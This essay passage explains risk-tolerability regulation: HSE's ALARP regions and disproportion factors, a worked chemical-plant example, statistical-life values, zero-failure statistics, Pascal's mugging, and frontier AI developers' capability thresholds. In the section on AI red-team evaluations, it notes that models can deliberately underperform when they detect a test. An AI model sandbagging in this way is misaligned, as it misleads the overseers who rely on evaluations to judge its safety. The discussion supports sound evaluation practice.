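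This is arguably fair because it gives priority to the people who already bear the most risk. It also avoids a sudden jump at the tolerability limit, above which the owner must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost.

HSE's second reason for a larger factor at higher risk is that estimates are imprecise and mistakes kill more people when the risk is high. But HSE notes in a footnote to the same guidance that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely events with severe consequences. So imprecision is also an argument for a large factor when a disaster is rare and severe, even if each person's own risk is low. HSE does give extra weight to accidents that could kill many people at once. Its stated reason is that society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each.

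### Three regions of risk

HSE's framework divides risks into three regions, using the limits introduced earlier:

| Region | Worker's annual risk of death | Public's annual risk of death | What the owner must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | Reduce the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate |
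| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Maintain good practice and make any other reasonably practicable improvement |

A risk can be tolerable without being acceptable. In its nuclear guide, HSE explains that tolerating a risk means living with it for some benefit while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible.

The upper limits rarely decide a case. HSE reports that in 1999/2000 the annual death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, 1 in 15,000 in mining and 1 in 21,000 in construction, all far below the limit for workers. For most workplaces, what the law requires therefore depends on comparing cost with benefit.

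Limits on each person's risk also do little to distinguish separate accidents from a single disaster. If 100 people each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year, they could face 100 unconnected dangers or one possible explosion that would kill them all. HSE has a separate guideline for the second case. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) explains that HSE treats the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if it is higher than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure came from a study of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. It therefore reflects a political judgement about one place, and HSE warns against applying it directly to very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

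In the lowest region, the risk is often low only because precautions are already in place. A boiler with a working safety valve may be very unlikely to explode, but removing the valve for that reason would be a mistake. A hospital would make the same mistake if it stopped preventing Pneumocystis because its patients no longer catch it. Whoever set the standard has also usually weighed its costs and benefits, so repeating the analysis at every site would take a lot of work and seldom change the answer.

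As with hang-gliding, some people can face a high risk even when the average is low. In the late 1990s, the average person in Britain had a 1 in 1,510,000 chance each year of being killed by a gas fire, a gas explosion or carbon monoxide, which is in the lowest region. But some landlords skipped simple safety checks on gas heaters, which put their tenants in much more danger. HSE responded with firm enforcement and publicity about annual checks.

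HSE has been less consistent about measures that go beyond good practice. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, covered sites with major accident hazards and assumed that no such measure was reasonably practicable in the lowest risk region. That amounts to a disproportion factor of zero, although the document added that owners should at least consider obvious and cheap measures. The guidance still in force for these sites says owners must adopt a measure whose benefits match its cost, even when the risk is close to broadly acceptable.

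### The price of preventing an explosion

HSE's checklist uses the example of a chemical plant that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year and will run for 25 years, so the chance of an explosion over its life is about 1 in 4,000. The table multiplies the cost of each kind of harm, based on HSE's 2003 money values, by that chance.

| Harm | People | Value per person | Total if the plant explodes | Expected harm over 25 years |
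|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £26,736,000 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £8,288,000 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £2,050,000 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £60,000 | £15 |
| All | 360 | | £37,134,000 | £9,283 |

So a measure that made the explosion impossible would be worth £9,283. HSE considers it unlikely that the company would have to spend more than 10 times that amount in this case, or about £93,000. If the measure only halved the chance of an explosion, the limit would be about £46,000.

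The example is a rough screening method, and a fuller analysis could lower or raise the limit. HSE allows owners to discount future safety benefits, counting them for less the later they come, at up to 1.5 percent a year, which lowers the limit to about £77,000. The company must also subtract its own savings from the cost of the measure, which raises the limit. If an explosion would also destroy £100 million of equipment, the measure saves the company £25,000 on average, and the limit without discounting rises to about £118,000.

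The probability is the least certain number in the calculation. HSE's guidance for inspectors of such sites says that estimates of how often an accident happens can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. An owner therefore can't reject a measure just because its cost is slightly over the limit. Suppose the limit is 10 times the benefit and the measure costs £200,000, which is about 22 times its benefit and so roughly twice the limit. If the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, HSE would not be convinced by the owner's case for refusing it.

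### What is a statistical life worth?

The £1,336,800 in the table is the value of many small reductions in risk that together prevent one death on average. If 100,000 people would each pay £13.37 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay about that sum to prevent, on average, one death among them. Economists call this the value of a statistical life, and HSE calls it the value of preventing a fatality. It is not the price of any particular person's life, and HSE says it is not a guide to compensation either.

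Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took its value for preventing a death from the one the transport department used to appraise new roads. It was about £1 million in 2001 and £1.65 million in 2008, and HSE doubles it for deaths from cancer. By the mid-2020s, the British value for road deaths was a little over £2 million, while the US Department of Transportation used about $13 million (roughly £10 million).

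A higher value of life raises the spending a regulator can demand, just as a disproportion factor does. At £10 million a life, removing the risk of 20 deaths at the plant would be worth £50,000 without any factor. At £2.2 million a life, it would be worth £11,000, so a British regulator would need a factor of between four and five to demand the same spending. Comparing how strict two countries are therefore requires looking at both the value of life and the factor.

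### Should the law favour safety?

Suppose a £50,000 measure would eliminate the risk of an explosion at HSE's plant. Under Hand's formula, the owner may leave it out, because it costs more than five times the £9,283 of harm it prevents. Under the British rule with a factor of 10, the owner must install it. The measure would be required at an annual explosion risk above 1 in 18,600 under Hand's formula and above 1 in 186,000 under the British rule. Both rules would require a £5,000 alarm that eliminated the same risk, and neither would require a £500,000 rebuild. They disagree only about measures that cost between one and ten times their benefit.

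The British rule therefore weights the comparison in favour of safety, and the obvious objection is that this wastes money. If 4,000 such plants each spent £93,000, the total of about £371 million would prevent, on average, one explosion that does £37 million of harm. The same money would prevent ten times as much harm if it went to measures whose benefits only just equalled their cost.

That comparison assumes the money would go to other safeguards, but a company excused from buying one need not spend the savings on safety. HSE makes the related point that when it considers a safety investment in the railways, it can't ask whether the National Health Service would make better use of the money, because that decision belongs to the government. The objection is stronger when the government is paying and could spend the money elsewhere.

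The factor can also favour an expensive measure when a much cheaper one would remove most of the risk. HSE tells inspectors to compare each option with the present situation, and to expect the one that leaves the least risk unless its cost is grossly disproportionate. Suppose a £10,000 valve would remove 90 percent of the risk at the plant, and a £90,000 redesign would remove all of it. The redesign costs 9.7 times its benefit of £9,283, so its cost is not grossly disproportionate if the factor is 10. Yet it costs £80,000 more than the valve and prevents only another £928 of harm, a ratio of 86. Under a literal reading of the guidance, the inspector would still expect the redesign. Inspectors should also compare each option with the next cheapest, because the last part of a risk is often the most expensive to remove.

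### The New Hampshire waste site

The best-known example of an expensive last step comes from American pollution law. *United States v. Ottati & Goss, Inc* (1990), an opinion Stephen Breyer wrote before he joined the US Supreme Court, dealt with a hazardous waste site near Kingston, New Hampshire. A company that had once run part of the site had already spent about $2.6 million cleaning the soil, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted further cleaning that would have cost another $9.3 million.

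The dispute was partly about PCBs, industrial chemicals that can cause cancer. The company planned to clean the soil to 50 parts per million or less, and the EPA wanted 20. The EPA based its figure almost entirely on a two-page calculation by one of its experts, who assumed that developers would build houses on the site and that small children would eat a little of the soil on 245 days a year for three and a half years. If the children ate soil on only 70 days a year, 70 parts per million might be just as safe. The company's witnesses thought housing was unlikely there. Breyer's court let the limit of 50 stand, and remarked that one might see the further cleaning as "a very high cost for very little extra safety".

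The EPA also wanted solvents and similar chemicals in the soil cut to 1 part per million, while the company's target was 10. If cancer risk is proportional to concentration, the ruling's figures imply that reaching both of the EPA's targets would have lowered a resident's lifetime risk by roughly 28 in a million. Even if a life is valued at the recent American figure of $13 million and every cancer is treated as fatal, that reduction is worth about $360 a person. To justify its $9.3 million cost, the extra cleaning would have had to protect about 25,000 people exposed for a lifetime on less than six acres. With a disproportion factor of 10, it would still have had to protect about 2,500.

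So the British rule would probably not have required the extra cleaning either. The demand for it came from assuming the worst at each step and not comparing the result with the cost. This case is a good argument against unlimited caution, but a weak one against a factor of 10.

The case is also less one-sided than it sounds, because tests found more than 10 parts per million of solvents in 33 of 62 pits dug at the site. Many of the 33 had at least ten times that level, and the company's own contractor seemed to accept 87 parts per million as a fair average. At that average, the extra cleaning would have had to protect about 5,200 people, or 520 with a factor of 10. The court accepted the company's target for solvents but found that the company had not met it, and sent that part of the case back for a further clean-up order.

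### When caution counts twice

Accident probabilities are easy to underestimate, which is the best reply to the objection that a disproportion factor wastes money. Suppose an engineer thinks the annual chance of an explosion is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. The average is about 1 in 27,000, nearly four times the middle figure. An owner who uses the middle figure therefore understates the expected harm, and a disproportion factor of about 4 would only correct that error. Owners also gain from choosing low estimates of the risk and high estimates of the cost, which is a good reason to make them prove that a safeguard is not worth its cost.

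But this defence works only if the estimates were not already cautious. HSE asks owners for conservative inputs and then applies the factor, so the same uncertainty can count twice. It would be clearer to include the uncertainty in the probability, where the evidence allows, and keep a separate factor for fairness to the people most at risk. Others could then see how much extra the owner was paying for fairness and argue about whether it was too much.

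In Britain, this argument is now mostly about nuclear power. Nuclear Engineering International quotes a report that says the ALARP rule "sometimes functions as a ratchet", demanding ever-lower risks for negligible benefit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* already lists as fallacies the ideas that owners must continually raise standards and must adopt every possible control. The complaint is therefore at least partly about how people apply the rule. Stop Sizewell C's *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025), from a group campaigning against a new nuclear station, argues that people generally apply it proportionately.

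The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. The government backed all 47 of the review's recommendations in March 2026. According to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, the government will also define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) discusses how much the reforms might reduce regulatory independence. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) points out that they could also matter outside the nuclear industry, because the same test applies across health and safety law. If the new definition were a single number, owners would find it easier to predict what an inspector will demand, but people whose risk is closest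 to the tolerability limit would lose the extra protection of a factor that rises with risk.

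## What if the probability is tiny or unknown?

A limit such as 1 in 10,000 helps only if someone can tell whether a risk is above or below it. Regulators can estimate the risk of death on farms by counting past deaths. If a plant has never exploded, they have to estimate the probability of an explosion from that clean record, a model or somebody's judgement.

### What a clean record shows

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It follows from the formula for repeated risks given earlier: if the failure rate were above 3/n, n trials would all succeed less than about 5 percent of the time. The bound on allergic shock after vitamin K injections came from this rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for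 n above 30, to surgeons who were reporting no complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without complications can rule out only complication rates above 5 percent.

To show that a risk lies below an action threshold, a tester needs a clean run of about 3 divided by that threshold.

| Action threshold | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 8,000 | 24,000 |
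| 1 in 78,000 (the heater switch) | 234,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

Even a system whose risk of failure is a tenth of the 1-in-8,000 threshold has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 24,000 trials. After one failure, the tester needs about 38,000 trials in total, instead of 24,000, to show that the risk is below the threshold. Cheaper safeguards have lower thresholds, so it takes more trials to show that they are unnecessary.

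The same arithmetic applies when AI developers test whether a model will produce harmful output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a benchmark of 520 harmful requests. A model that refuses all of them could still comply with about 0.57 percent of such requests. Kaur also calculates how much a clean result, with all 520 refused, should change a tester's beliefs. Suppose the tester thinks the model is equally likely to comply with 1 request in 100 or 1 in 200. A clean result cuts the probability of the higher rate from 50 to about 7 percent. If the two candidate rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the probability falls only to 44 percent, and if they are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, it hardly changes.

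These calculations require independent trials that resemble real use. Five hundred rewordings of one request may provide little more evidence than one trial, and Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect a test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported failure rate of 0 percent may not mean zero failures if the report omits the number of trials or how it rounded. Four failures in 1,000 trials would round to 0 percent, and even zero failures in ten trials is compatible with a true failure rate of 26 percent.

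Testers can also mislead themselves by choosing when to stop. Suppose a system fails once in 8,000 uses, and its developer tries to fix each failure, starts counting again, and stops at the first run of 24,000 uses without a failure. If the fixes achieve nothing, each run still has a 5 percent chance of being clean, so ten attempts give a 40 percent chance of at least one clean run from a system that is no safer. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on the chance that the next session reveals a kind of failure nobody has seen before, and this bound stays valid however often the developer checks it. The developer has to check separately that the fixes for known failures work.

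### Averaging over what the risk might be

Using an upper bound as an estimate can overstate a risk. Under regulatory guidance, companies should use the rule of three to calculate the frequency of a side effect that doctors first report after a drug has gone on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make the side effect look more common than it is. If 3,000 people took the drug in trials without having the reaction, the rule gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, even if the true rate is 1 in 100,000.

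The decision about a safeguard depends on the mean probability. Expected harm is proportional to it, so we average the possible values, as with the engineer's estimates of an explosion, and weight each by how likely it is. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a risk is 1 in 1,000,000 and a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The mean is

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001009

or about 1 in 9,900. Someone who used the more likely value would understate the expected harm a hundredfold. Averaging the orders of magnitude instead, which gives 1 in 500,000, would still understate it fiftyfold. The safeguard with a threshold of 1 in 8,000 is narrowly not worth using at this mean. It would be worth using if the chance of the higher risk were above about 12 percent, even though the risk would still most likely be 1 in 1,000,000.

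Using the upper bound in place of the mean can even make people less cautious. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe how Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 13,000 for the test's false-positive rate. Her chance of having the disorder came to 1.8 percent with that bound, but 5.3 percent with the mean rate, which they put at 1 in 14,000. The upper bound made the danger to the baby look smaller because it made a false alarm look more likely.

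But calculating a mean requires a starting belief, and a record without failures does little to correct a bad one. In another example from Winkler and colleagues, 167 patients receive a new dye for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. Someone who starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely gets a mean of 0.59 percent. Winkler and colleagues start from the old dye's rate of 0.15 percent, with a 95 percent chance that the new rate is below 0.75 percent, and get 0.022 percent. The first mean is 27 times the second, though both use the same data. A starting belief based on similar drugs is easier to defend than one that treats a 50 percent reaction rate as a serious possibility, but anyone who reports the mean should also report the starting belief.

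### When the risk model is wrong

For risks too rare to test, experts often calculate a probability from theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a calculation gives only the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possible flaw alone adds a risk of 1 in a million, so the reader should put the total risk at about a thousand times the reported figure. Calculating the original figure more precisely doesn't change this. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies the argument to courts, quotes a physicist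 who spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10^40. Under the same assumptions about error, the risk would still be about 1 in a million.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored reactions in one form of lithium. The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the risk of destroying the Earth through one exotic form of matter at less than 2 in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw somewhere. The accelerator had run for five years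 before two researchers noticed that part of the reasoning was unsound. It used the Earth's survival as evidence that the risk was low, but any living observer would see that the Earth had survived, whatever the risk. The researchers' corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original.

An error can go in either direction, but when a report puts a risk at 1 in a billion, the true risk could be far higher and only slightly lower. A more serious objection is that the result depends mostly on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which is usually a guess. A mistake in a proof that a machine is safe doesn't show that the machine is dangerous, so a reader who finds one should go back to the probability of disaster she assumed before seeing the proof. If there is no plausible way for the machine to cause a disaster, that probability could be far below 1 in 1,000.

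Ord and colleagues accept that the chance of disaster given a flaw in the safety argument is the hardest number to estimate, so they work out how low it would have to be. For the Large Hadron Collider, a later and more powerful accelerator, they suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of destroying the Earth would then have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent, and they saw no argument for a figure that low. They were considering whether to allow an activity that could kill everyone.

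The same correction often doesn't change the decision about an ordinary safeguard. If the threshold for using it is a risk of 1 in 8,000, it doesn't matter whether the risk is 1 in a billion or 1 in a million. But if an analysis has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and the harm has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in that case, the possible error alone contributes a risk of 1 in 2,000. That is above the threshold, so the safeguard is worth using. The best way to lower that figure is to find a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000.

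Not every imaginable disaster has a probability of at least 1 percent. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, published by From the New World, objects to assuming otherwise in debates about AI, and points out that 40 tosses of a coin all land heads less than once in a trillion tries. That is true of a fair coin, but if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the coin has two heads, the probability of 40 heads is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred million times higher. So a very low probability can be reasonable, but only if there are good reasons to trust the model that produced it.

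### Does a worse disaster lower the bar?

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. The formula for the action threshold, c / (r × S), supports his argument. If the harm becomes ten times worse while the safeguard's burden and effectiveness stay the same, the threshold falls to a tenth of its previous value.

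Price illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA managers aimed for no more than 1 catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while NASA engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The launch was worth delaying even if the engineers had only a small chance of being right. A manager who gave them a 5 percent chance should have used a mean risk of about 1 in 2,000, fifty times the official target. Waiting for a warmer day was also an unusually small burden.

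But severity is only one of the three quantities in the formula. If no known safeguard would reduce a risk, or the only one that works is enormously burdensome, even a worse disaster may not justify acting. Price's principle is strongest as advice about what to investigate, because looking into a risk is usually far less of a burden than giving up the activity.

The principle works less well for deciding whether to allow an activity. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial flights, roughly 1 in 10 million, as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from an AI system that could threaten humanity. If an airliner carries 160 people, the death of 8 billion is 50 million times worse, and reducing the acceptable probability in proportion gives 1 in 500 trillion. No test could demonstrate a risk that low, and the chance of a flaw in any argument for it would be far greater than the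 risk itself. A limit that nothing can be shown to meet amounts to a ban, whatever the activity's benefits. The accident rate is also per flight, and it isn't obvious what would count as one "flight" for an AI system.

### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

If the probability threshold for acting keeps falling as the stakes rise, extreme enough claims could justify almost any action. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007 and Nick Bostrom retold in 2009, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you many times over by magic. You don't believe it, so the stranger promises more. However small a probability you give the claim, a large enough promise makes the expected gain exceed what's in your wallet.

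Safeguards can produce the same result. Suppose a £1 precaution removes 80 percent of a chance of killing all 8 billion people, and each life counts as £2,000,000. The action threshold is then about 1 in 13 quadrillion, and counting future generations would lower it further. Nobody can tell a probability that small from one a thousand times smaller. An inventive person could justify any number of £1 precautions this way.

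One solution is to treat probabilities below a cutoff as zero. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, because such men do not worry about that risk. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton defends ignoring very small probabilities, but his own cutoff is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, and he allows that other people's may differ. The two cutoffs differ by a factor of 200 billion, and neither is derived from a more basic principle. Buffon also mistook the men's lack of a remedy for a lack of concern. If a glass of water could remove the day's risk of dying, a man of 56 would be foolish not to drink it. Regulators avoid this mistake when they use negligible-risk levels only to direct inspectors' attention and still require cheap precautions against risks below those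 levels.

Whether a risk falls below a cutoff also depends on how people divide it up. On Buffon's rule, a driver should ignore the tiny risk of a fatal accident on each trip and never wear a belt, yet take seriously the 1 percent risk that those trips add up to over fifty years. A company could likewise get below a cutoff by assessing each of its thousand valves separately. A defender of cutoffs has to say which trips or valves to count together, which is hard to do without first asking whether the safeguard is worthwhile. A lower cutoff has the same problem, though people would have to divide the risk more finely to get below it.

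Some philosophers, including Hayden Wilkinson, conclude that we should follow expected value even in extreme cases. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas set out the argument that makes this hard to avoid. It starts with a certain good outcome and exchanges it for a 99 percent chance of an enormously better one, which seems an improvement. Each further exchange cuts the probability by 1 percent of its current value and raises the stakes enormously. After about 1,400 exchanges, the chance of getting anything at all is below 1 in a million. If each exchange is an improvement, and a series of improvements always leads to something better than the starting point, the final gamble is better than the certain outcome. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must either refuse one of the exchanges, however much it offers for a slight loss of probability, or deny that a series of improvements always leads to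 something better.

The argument doesn't oblige anyone to pay the mugger, because it takes the probabilities as given. A stranger who promises a thousand times more is also less believable, and if the probability falls faster than the promise grows, the expected gain shrinks. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, adds that people who choose the plan that looks best tend to have overestimated its value, and that this error grows as the estimates become more speculative. At such tiny probabilities, an action can also have equally unlikely effects in the opposite direction. Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody knows how this could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel.

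A claim about a disaster deserves weight when there is some reason to think the safeguard makes the disaster less likely rather than more. This test is based on evidence, so unlike a probability cutoff, it doesn't depend on how people divide up the risk. People can still disagree about what counts as a reason.

### The chance that the safeguard matters

Price answers the mugging objection by saying that the probabilities people claim for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes the same reply. It reports that people who work on AI safety, when asked how likely humanity was to go extinct within ten years, gave figures such as 10, 20 and 50 percent. The paper's own rough guess is 1 percent. People who chose to work on the problem are likely to give high answers, but even 1 percent is far higher than the mugger's odds.

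A reader commenting under the essay explains that this reply is incomplete, because a disaster can be fairly likely while the chance that one person's work prevents it is minute. The relevant probability is p × r, the chance that the safeguard prevents the disaster. If the risk is 1 percent and someone's career removes one hundred-millionth of it, p × r is 1 in 10 billion. A law that removed a hundredth of the same risk would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the disaster. Anyone who raises or answers the mugging objection should say which action they mean.

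A tiny p × r isn't suspicious in itself. A vitamin K injection has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving a particular baby from a fatal late bleed, but doctors can be confident of that figure because they have records of millions of births. If a thousand engineers together remove a tenth of a risk, each removes a ten-thousandth of it on average, and the work is worth doing if its total benefit exceeds its total burden. The mugging objection applies when nobody has evidence for the total effect either.

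### Worst cases on both sides

Some rules are meant to work without probabilities. Under the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version is consistent with the action threshold, because an uncertain risk still has a mean and "cost-effective" requires weighing the safeguard's burden. Stronger versions require whoever proposes an activity to prove that it is safe, which for a rare harm can take millions of trials without that harm.

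The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because regulation creates risks of its own. But he has also argued that in some cases where regulators can't assign probabilities at all, they should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The case for this rule is strongest when one option could end in catastrophe and regulators would lose little by avoiding it.

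This rule is less useful when the safeguard also has a terrible worst case. In 1992, a parent who feared that vitamin K injections caused leukaemia faced a possible death from cancer with the injection and a possible death from a brain haemorrhage without it. These outcomes were about equally bad, so the rule couldn't settle the choice. A heater switch that trips on a freezing night could kill a frail resident, just as a fire could. In both cases, the sensible choice depends on which death is more likely.

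People also usually know something about a probability. Anyone who has seen 24,000 trials without harm knows that the risk is probably below 1 in 8,000, and it would be perverse to ignore that and reason from the worst case. The rule is more useful when the safeguard can't do much damage. At worst, a jumper who checks her parachute a second time might lose her place on the plane, and she doesn't need to estimate the chance of a torn canopy to see that the check is worthwhile.

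### Finding out more before acting

When the probability is uncertain, people can also postpone the decision and study the risk. The value of a study depends on more than the mean. A town that knows its risk is exactly 1 in 9,900 has nothing to learn, but a town with a 90 percent chance of a 1 in 1,000,000 risk and a 10 percent chance of a 1 in 1,000 risk has about the same mean and may learn a great deal. This is why Winkler and colleagues say a decision about running more trials requires the full range of possible probabilities.

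Suppose the safeguard's threshold is 1 in 8,000, so the uncertain town would narrowly decide against it. A perfect study would have a 10 percent chance of finding that the risk is 1 in 1,000. At that risk, the safeguard's benefit is eight times its burden, a net gain of seven burdens. The study is therefore worth 0.1 × 7, or 0.7 of a burden, per person. That is too little to justify expensive tests for each person, but one study can inform everyone's decision. If the burden is 70 pence per person a year and the safeguard would cover 100,000 people, the town could reasonably pay up to £49,000 for each year the results stay relevant.

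Studying the risk is no reason to leave people unprotected in the meantime. If the safeguard costs nothing to start or stop, the town should use it now whenever the mean risk is above the threshold, and stop if the study goes against it. A set-up cost, K, that the town can't recover makes waiting more attractive. Let q be the probability that the study will support the safeguard. If the study takes a year, acting now gains a year's net benefit, but wastes K if the results are unfavourable. Acting now is better when

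mean risk × r × S − c > (1 − q) × K

where c is the burden for that year. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that the risk is 1 in 1,000 a year and a 75 percent chance that it is negligible. The mean is 1 in 4,000, twice the threshold, so the net benefit of a year's protection equals one year's burden. The safeguard is worth installing at once if K is less than about sixteen months' burden. If it costs more than that to install, the town should wait for the study, even though the safeguard would be worthwhile on the mean risk alone over a long enough period.

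A safeguard can also make it harder to learn how large the risk is. A hospital that gives every patient a drug against Pneumocystis pneumonia can't observe the risk to untreated patients. It could instead give the drug to randomly chosen groups of patients first and compare them with the rest, if the evidence for and against the drug is balanced enough to make this ethical.

Waiting without a study is useful only if ordinary use provides evidence about the risk. In the town with the 90 and 10 percent chances, 1,000 uneventful uses would lower the mean risk from 1 in 9,900 to about 1 in 25,000, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 would probably have caused a disaster by then. Distinguishing a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 1,000,000 would take hundreds of thousands of uses. If the first evidence is likely to be the disaster itself, a year of waiting will hardly change the mean, so a reversible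 safeguard that would be worth using after that year is worth using from the start.

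## At what level of risk do AI developers and lawmakers require safeguards?

Many of the worst harms feared from AI have never happened, so nobody can estimate their probability by counting past cases. But developers can test what a model is able to do, so Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tie their safeguards mostly to a model's abilities. Their safety policies do not set a probability of disaster above which a safeguard is required, and neither do the laws that California and New York have passed for the most advanced models.

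### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold combines a probability with a severity. For example, a developer might decide that a model must not add more than 1 in 10,000 to the annual chance of a cyber attack that does $1 billion of damage. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to break into a well-defended company network without human help, at which a model's developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards.

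A developer can test a model's hacking skills before releasing it, but to estimate the risk, the developer also has to know how many people would misuse the model, how much damage they would do, and how much of that damage they would have done without it. Similarly, an electrician can test a heater for a faulty thermostat, but the chance of a fire also depends on how often people use the heater and what they keep next to it. Partly because risk is harder to estimate, capability thresholds are the usual choice. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found them in 9 of 12 published safety policies.

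In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues (2024) recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that figure to help set its capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those when making decisions about a particular model. They argue that a capability threshold needs a justification. If two developers set their thresholds at different abilities, neither can show that the other is wrong without considering how much harm each ability would lead to.

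Suppose a developer will accept $10 million a year of additional expected damage from cyber attacks. It expects attackers to use its model in 1,000 attacks a year that would not otherwise have happened, each doing $1 million of damage if it succeeds. It can accept ten successful attacks a year, so the capability threshold is a 1 percent success rate in a realistic test. If the developer released the model in a way that led to 10,000 such attacks a year, the threshold would fall to 0.1 percent.

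The main objection is that these estimates are unreliable. If the figure of 1,000 attacks is ten times too low, the threshold is ten times too high. A developer that wants to release a model could also choose inputs that favor release. But a developer that sets a capability threshold by intuition makes the same guesses without writing them down, so nobody else can correct them.

Capability thresholds also tend to merge two decisions that earlier sections kept separate, whether a risk is tolerable and whether a safeguard is worth using. Under the Seoul commitments, which leading developers have adopted, companies set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. These thresholds are tolerability limits, and a low-burden safeguard may still be worth using on a model just below one. Google DeepMind (2025) states that it applies some safeguards before a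 model reaches its thresholds, which is the right practice if those safeguards have a low burden.

### Three policies on cyber attacks

The policies differ most clearly on cyber attacks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cyber attacks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, sets one for cyber attacks, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical.

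| Policy | Cyber threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | Nothing under this policy |
| Google DeepMind | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | A written safety case, and a decision that the remaining risk is acceptable, before general release |
| OpenAI, High | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Safeguards before release |
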